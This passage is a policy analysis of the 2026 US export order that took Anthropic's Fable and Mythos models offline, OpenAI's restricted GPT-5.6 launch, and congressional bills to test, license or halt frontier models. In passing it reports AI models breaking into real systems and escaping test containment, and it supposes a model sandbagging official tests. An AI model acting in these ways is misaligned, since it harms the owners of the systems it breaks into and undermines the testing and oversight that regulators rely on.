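|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Well, since weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled technical information | Arguably, if Commerce identifies the information |
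| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly under past guidance |

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the last of these and finds Commerce's position novel and uncertain. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not a release because the technology has not been revealed. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the view that using software in the cloud is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code.

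Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so it can hardly deny the danger. If a rival can reproduce much of a model by using it, access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

The essay replies by comparing models with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code it can run. The regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Someone with object code has a complete copy of the program, while a distiller has only a collection of answers and needs the developer's servers to get more. Treating access as a release therefore seems even less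 natural.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers might qualify, such as detailed help with building a controlled hacking tool, and those answers do reach the user. But Lutnick's letter named no such items and controlled the models as a whole, so it also stopped foreigners from asking for a recipe or a translation.

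In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The vote suggests that the House thought Commerce needed more power, which makes it harder to argue that Commerce clearly had that power already. It doesn't settle what existing law means, though, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt.

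Commerce could also have tried to use the sanctions laws, which cover more kinds of transactions and already restrict some cloud services for Russia. But those laws protect the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. According to the Harvard essay, they would be an even weaker legal basis than export law.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce had issued a clearer control on AI models 17 months earlier, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule also limited exports of advanced chips.

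Open-weight models were exempt because a licence can't restrict access to a file that anyone can download. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. This second exemption was a version of Hoefer's incremental test, since restricting a closed model achieves little if a rival can download a stronger one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown and Reddie describe the control on weights as unenforced, while the Harvard essay treats it as rescinded. Either way, Commerce could not simply cite an active public rule in June 2026 and show that Anthropic had broken it.

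Even a working version of the rule would not have shut down Fable, because it controlled copies of weights and did not require a licence for each foreign customer who used a model online. It might not have covered Mythos either. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above 10^26, and Mythos was not among them. The administration withdrew this narrow rule, which had a public threshold, and then used a private letter to impose a much wider restriction on two models.

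As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models, using its temporary category for new technologies that its ordinary control list does not yet cover. Developers would then know which abilities concerned the government, and the same rule would apply to everyone. Commerce would still have to explain why online use is an export.

### OpenAI's limited launch

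OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month and had expected to release it to the public. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. One source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

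OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on June 26. The company had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, including people who defend networks. But OpenAI accepted the limits as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

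CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

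The White House denied that it had approved anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official's statement that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. But Lutnick had recently written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, except by the narrow distinction that Fable was under an export order and GPT-5.6 was not.

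### Licensing without a licensing law

When Trump signed the June 2 order, Dean Ball, who had worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, predicted that the supposedly voluntary tests would become a system of prior approval. After the GPT-5.6 request, he wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials who would have to apply them.

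In August, Adam Conner made a fuller case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He argued that the administration was now setting the standards for new models, deciding when companies could release them and choosing who got them early, without a law that allowed it. He considered the order against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and Ball's organisation is on the right, so opposition to Trump does not explain their agreement.

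By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable, and a binding order followed. OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6 and was able to release it widely in less than two weeks. A developer comparing these two June cases would conclude that it is safer to agree to such requests. Kessler encouraged that conclusion in July, when he told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

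There are reasons for doubt. OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its cooperation. It also had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. And the two cases came in one month, while agencies were still designing the testing scheme, so they might have been a temporary improvisation, which was OpenAI's view.

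Later releases offer some evidence on this question, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of its "Critical" cyber rating, yet the government still asked OpenAI to release it first to about 20 partners. GPT-6.2 Astra did get that rating, and OpenAI released it in November with tighter safeguards. If officials were holding back models purely because of their abilities, one would expect them to have been much stricter with Astra.

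But Astra's release does not show that companies can now ignore the government. Officials may have privately examined the model and its safeguards under the framework that the agencies completed in August, and been satisfied. The administration had still not published that framework by October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell whether a release had official approval. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer refused an official request, launched its model anyway and suffered no consequences.

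For now, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of June and early July, but it is less certain that it describes the system since then. The government could still send another letter, and companies may cooperate because of that threat even if it never does.

### The case for the government

Defenders of the order can argue that Congress deliberately gave Commerce broad and fast powers over emerging technology, and that nobody in 2018 could have listed every dangerous invention. They can also argue that an agency may change its guidance when the facts change, and that BIS wrote its opinions on cloud software before any online service could find unknown flaws in operating systems and write code to exploit them. Rozenshtein, who criticises how the government acted, calls the order's legal basis plausible on its face.

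The practical argument is stronger. The United States had no licensing law, and the June 2 order gave officials no power to stop a release. If they sincerely believed that a model available to hundreds of millions of people could help a foreign military attack American networks, they had few tools that worked within hours, and export law was one of them. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

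Some observers also thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you. This criticism is a little unfair, since a company should not have to choose between warning people about a product and being allowed to sell it. If warnings lead to shutdowns, other developers will have a reason to say less about the dangers of their models.

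The case for urgency does not justify the order's breadth. A letter limited to users in the countries that worried Lutnick would have fitted the regulations better, although Anthropic might have struggled to identify all of them. A demand to restrict Fable's cybersecurity functions for two weeks would have addressed the reported weakness more directly. The order also disrupted cyber defence. AISI lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and so did partners who were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did.

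William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that in the longer term, strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology. He gave night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption as earlier examples. But he also thought weak controls were unsafe, because exported technology tends to end up in China and Russia.

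### Secrecy, favouritism and the courts

The public learned what was in the June 12 letter because reporters obtained copies. Private letters are normal in export control because publicity could warn a smuggler, but that reason hardly applies to a product that disappears for millions of users the same evening. Other developers could not tell which test result would bring them a similar letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

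Secrecy makes favouritism harder to rule out, and the administration had given people reasons to suspect favouritism. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded in February by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

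The GPT-5.6 request weakens that suspicion, since it came within two weeks and affected Anthropic's main rival. But the two companies were not treated equally. OpenAI got a request before launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic got a binding order after launch and lost a product people were already using. Hostility alone also doesn't explain later events. Models from both companies broke into real systems that summer, and the White House's main public response was to invite both companies to sign an accord.

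Even an honest administration would face suspicion under this arrangement, because early access to a model is so valuable. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election and keeps it from the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without published lists or criteria, the excluded party might never find out.

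A court could check such abuses, but bringing a case would be difficult. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable. Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the First Amendment could become important because creating or using a language model might count as protected expression.

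The first challenge came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes software for lawyers. Its programmers in Canada had lost access to Fable. The company sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the act allows and asking the court to cancel it. Anthropic was negotiating with the same department and needed an agreement more urgently than a ruling, so it did not join the case.

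Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Courts are often unwilling to rule on an order that no longer applies, so the government may be able to use the same power again before any judge decides whether online access is an export. A developer under a future order would have a similar incentive to settle, because a few weeks offline could hurt it more than accepting the government's conditions.

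On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Conner and Rozenshtein also want Congress to write the rules, and Conner would require the government to disclose any restriction and let a court review it.

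## Bills in Congress to test, license or block frontier models

When the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline in June 2026, no federal statute required anyone to test a frontier model, and that was still true in early December. Members of Congress had written many bills by then, but none had passed either chamber. The newest bills were much stronger than those of a year earlier. Three of them would let the government stop a dangerous model, and one would also let it limit how fast models improve.

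### From a testing programme to a national framework

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, should test advanced AI. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would set up a programme of standardised and classified tests within 90 days to estimate how likely a system was to cause a serious incident. It would have 360 days, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also study options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", a more drastic idea than any in later bills.

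In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered some subjects far from frontier safety, such as mass layoffs. Its main proposal was to use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers' safety work under government supervision. The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to answers published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

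In exchange, the plan would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, suspending SB 53 and RAISE. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that preempting state laws would make it do more harm than good.

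Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after releasing the draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and other members were proposing blunter measures. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September Senator John Kennedy prepared another kill-switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders sought a ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

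Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. But Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning. Anyone who starts training such a model becomes a frontier developer and must publish a report on it by its release. Heavier duties depend on how much the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous three years.

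| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by an IVO |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier however capable its models were, and would not need a framework or an audit.

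The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a serious flaw, because algorithms keep improving and even Mythos may have used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard if they are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. The bill uses SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.

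Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster well enough to tell 2% from 6%, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Under this test, large benefits to customers can also justify a risk to people who never use the model.

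A developer would choose its own IVO, which would give the IVO a reason to be lenient, much as banks' fees gave credit-rating agencies a reason to be generous before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill tries to counter this by requiring IVOs to hold a government licence. To get one, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would lose the licence if the models it checked turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so IVOs would have a reason to put their warnings in writing.

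An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. Together they could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

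This procedure would have improved on the June letter to Anthropic by requiring Lutnick to give reasons, list the conditions for lifting the order, and send a copy to Congress. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But they could still use export law for a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military users that Lutnick cited in June.

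The bill would have given officials 180 days to write the main rules, and existing large developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Developers that failed to meet a duty could have faced penalties of $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. States could have kept general laws and rules on how people use AI, but not their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

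In Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said that rules fixed in statute would fail and "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work. Other safety groups were less satisfied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the preemption and pointed out that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

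Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the cosponsors, wanted to add requirements for containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text treats "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident. It also covers theft of weights even if nobody gets hurt, which California's law doesn't. But a report filed after a model has broken into a company's computers does nothing for that company.

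### Three stronger bills

By early December, Trahan had revised FRONTIER, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

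| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests or checks | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standard | Regulator must approve the model | Safety standards set by the government |
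| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
| Stricter state laws on catastrophic risk | Overridden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows the sharpest change. In June and July, the sponsors of the leading federal bill treated preemption as necessary to get a national law, but by December none of the three bills would override a stronger state law. That change left Trahan without her Republican partner, Obernolte, as a formal supporter of the revised bill, though she said she was still talking to him.

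Schiff's bill has the clearest rule about release. It would create a full licensing requirement, under which developers would need approval before putting an advanced model on the market. Hashim and colleagues describe this as making the Trump administration's informal practice official. A statute could at least address Dean Ball's complaint in June that the informal practice didn't tell companies whom to ask or what to prove.

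The SAFE draft goes further. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Showing unacceptable danger would probably be easier than showing the imminent catastrophe that the July version of FRONTIER required.

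Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This would settle the main question in the class action over Hugging Face, where the plaintiffs argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. The sponsors' November announcement adds safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

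### One model under the three bills

A hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Early tests show that the model can take over a hardened corporate network for a few hundred dollars, roughly what AISI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. The example assumes that all the duties in the bills are already in force.

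Under FRONTIER's July text, the company can train the model without permission. Because the company is in the top tier, an IVO can already look at its records and internal assessments. The company must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use the model internally and whether to release it. The IVO then examines the safeguards. If it thinks they are weak but sees no imminent catastrophe, it can recommend improvements. In that case, the Secretary can't use the emergency power to stop the launch.

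If the IVO sees an imminent catastrophe, it refers the case within 72 hours. The company will answer that its safeguards stop customers from hacking anyone, so the risk is not "present or impending". The outcome depends on whether officials can show that the safeguards fail or that someone is about to steal the weights. Without an order, the company publishes its report and releases the model. The revised bill also relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standard, but California could add its own tougher rule.

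Under MONITOR, the independent verifier reports on the same hacking tests, but the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. An official who can't decide therefore holds up the release, whereas under FRONTIER the same indecision in effect allows it. MONITOR's regulator would probably want strong safeguards, and perhaps a period in which only defenders could use the model, like the one OpenAI arranged for GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Licensing a model at release does less about accidents during testing, when most of the summer's break-ins happened.

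Under SAFE, government evaluators work on site and test a model before the company's own engineers start using it for everyday work, so officials learn about its hacking ability months before a launch. If the model falls short of the federal standards, the company has to fix it, and the Secretary can refuse the release. If a model passes and later enters a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated job, the company is liable even though nobody told the model to do that.

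SAFE deals best with this particular model, as long as the evaluators keep their tests contained. AISI's accident in July, when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, shows that tests can escape containment even when officials are in charge.

### Limiting how fast models improve

The most unusual part of the SAFE draft would let CAISI limit the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

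This power responds to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next one even faster. Capability thresholds are a poor defence because a model could pass several before anyone had designed tests for the first. Slowing the process would give testers and the people who repair software time to keep up.

CAISI could, for example, bar a company from doubling the length of hacking task its models can complete more than once every six months. That would permit fourfold growth a year, compared with the nearly sixfold growth AISI estimated in February. Or it could limit inputs, perhaps by capping the computing power AI agents may use for experiments no human has reviewed.

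Both kinds of limit have problems. A company could hardly obey a legal limit on a quantity that even AISI struggles to measure, and it might also make its model underperform on the official test. Inputs are easier to count, but a new algorithm could produce a large jump without more inputs. The rule about human oversight looks the most practical of the three, since an inspector can check who approved an experiment. However, an engineer who approved hundreds of experiments a day would satisfy the rule without supervising much.

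The idea has support inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to an announcement by the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE draft would give a US agency a legal power before most of those tools exist. The letter's call for an international effort matters because a limit on American companies alone would help foreign rivals catch up.

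Representative George Whitesides' Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a modest bill that would supply some of the missing measurements SAFE's pacing power would need. CAISI would track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, and federal testers could ask companies how much of this work they complete without human review.

In November Dario Amodei proposed a more specific plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would allow at most four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however quickly the models worked. The waiting period would be easy to check once "much stronger" was defined.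 Amodei opposed a general pause.

### Anthropic's leaked bill and a duty of care

A month before Amodei's essay, Politico published a much weaker bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 and FRONTIER count as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

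Anthropic's draft sounds much like FRONTIER but differs in two ways. FRONTIER's July text would require verifiers to earn a licence, while Anthropic's draft would only require them to register. And according to The Next Web, Anthropic's draft would make the government prove its case in court before blocking a model, whereas FRONTIER would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge unfamiliar with frontier models might need weeks to decide, and the model could be widely used by then.

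Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He has a point, but the existing power to do so rested on a disputed reading of export law that no judge had tested. Anthropic had lost two products to that power in one evening, so it had an obvious commercial reason and a fair legal one to want a court involved. Its draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

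Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had been making since June. Amodei's November plan was stronger because it included blocking risky training. The company may have changed its mind after the backlash, or it may ask for less in private drafts than its chief executive does in essays. The text it supports next year should show which explanation is right.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a national AI law that would instead require developers to meet a duty of care to their users. The duty resembles the one in SB 1047 but isn't limited to catastrophes, and officials wouldn't need to foresee each new danger. But it wouldn't cover a hospital that an attacker disables with a model, because the hospital isn't the model's user. SAFE's liability for harm to third parties is better suited to the cyberattacks governments fear, though it too works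 only after the damage.

### Objections to the bills

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that would protect it from competition. Anderljung and colleagues gave a similar warning about licensing in 2023.

Anthropic's leaked draft, though, suggests that the bigger danger is a different kind of capture, in which industry helps write weak rules. In it, Anthropic asked for limits on the government's power to block models, whereas a company trying to crush its rivals would have asked for strict licensing. FRONTIER's July text partly reflected this concern by requiring yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

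The lack of testing staff is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposals from OpenAI, points out that a rule requiring tests before release works only as well as CAISI can carry them out. If the agency can't keep up, it must either delay safe models or let dangerous ones through. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about the July bill, which creates the new under secretary in one line of its definitions but gives that person a long list of rules to write.

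One reply is to use private verifiers, as FRONTIER and MONITOR do, and have the government's own technical staff develop good tests. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI to develop those tests, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be set up faster than a new industry of verifiers and be more independent.

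The money is small by the industry's standards. If CAISI spent its current $15 million only on those five laboratories, it would have $3 million for each. The $100 million in the June draft would provide $20 million each. SAFE's evaluators would need roughly the larger sum, and salaries that could compete with those at the companies they inspect.

The bills' effect on small developers depends on the bills' thresholds. Under FRONTIER's July text, a start-up that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would have to file a few reports but would not need an audit, and it would have no obligations if it stayed below 10^26 operations. This burden is light, but a licensing law like MONITOR could impose a heavier one, because a large company with several products can wait for approval more easily than a start-up with one.

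Open-weight models are harder to accommodate because a regulator can order changes to a chatbot after approving it but can't recall published weights. It will therefore tend to be cautious about approving them. Critics can fairly argue that this would push American developers out of open models while foreign ones remained available to download. Supporters can reply that a release needs more care when it can't be reversed. FRONTIER takes a middle position by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

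The SAFE draft also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt models in an emergency almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If AISI's February trend continued, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Agencies need time to write standards and hire people, but Congress could let CAISI start testing within weeks under its existing agreements and allow 18 months only for the rules that need it. Otherwise the Secretary would have an emergency power for the first 18 months but no agreed standard for using it, which is close to the situation in June.

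### A Democratic Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI decided few races, but campaign groups favouring safety rules did well, the industry's groups did badly, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

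All the existing bills will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democratic committee chairs can then give them hearings and votes they didn't get in 2026. In the Senate, most bills still need 60 votes to end debate, so they will need some Republican support.

President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none, so in practice a law needs Trump's signature. He could give it. In September he signed an accord that says it might make sense to turn its commitments into law, and his task force has been demanding incident reports even though no statute backs its demands.

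State law is the most likely obstacle to these bills. The White House asked Congress in March to override state AI laws, and the December bills would leave the stronger ones in force. The obvious compromise is a strict federal law that replaces the states' rules on catastrophic risk. Whether Democrats would accept it probably depends on how much they trust this administration to enforce the federal law. If Trump signed the SAFE draft in late July 2027, most of its duties would begin in late January 2029, just after he leaves office, but his Commerce Secretary could use the emergency power almost immediately.

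## How companies, investors and forecasters estimate regulatory risk

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, eleven days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable and Mythos offline. It therefore had to describe the risk of government intervention to prospective investors. Companies usually describe this risk in words, while forecasters try to estimate its probability. The price investors pay partly reflects their own estimate.

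### What companies tell investors

A company that lists its shares in the United States must first publish a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

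*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or spread to its other models. The company also disclosed that its measures for complying with export rules had sometimes failed, and told investors that stricter rules in the West could let competitors elsewhere move faster. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company listed the White House's scheme for examining models before deployment as another risk. It also thought its views on AI safety might lead officials to enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against rivals.

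The dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard such risks are to estimate. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the "supply chain risk" label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its reputation could suffer however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

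Anthropic also connected greater capability with greater danger, telling investors that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. The day after the June order, Duprey (2026) had already argued in *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* that breakthroughs may be worth less than investors assume if a model that crosses some level of ability triggers regulatory restrictions.

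A long list of risks in a company's prospectus is poor evidence that any of them is likely. Shareholders can sue if the company leaves out a serious risk, while listing one that never happens does the company little harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus.

OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027 and has no public prospectus, but a document it gave investors lists its reliance on Microsoft and a possible conflict around Taiwan among its risks. A spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been "in place for years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, cloud computing and other software, so losing one model for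 a few weeks would threaten a much smaller share of their revenue than of OpenAI's.

Some investment analysts gave regulation little prominence before the order. On June 1, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) scored OpenAI on capital efficiency, revenue, access to computing, governance and competitive position, with no separate category for regulation. After the order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk", and argued that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

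### A worked estimate

Splitting the loss into days and daily revenue makes regulatory risk easier to estimate:

expected loss = (probability of intervention × days of restriction × revenue lost per day) + compliance cost

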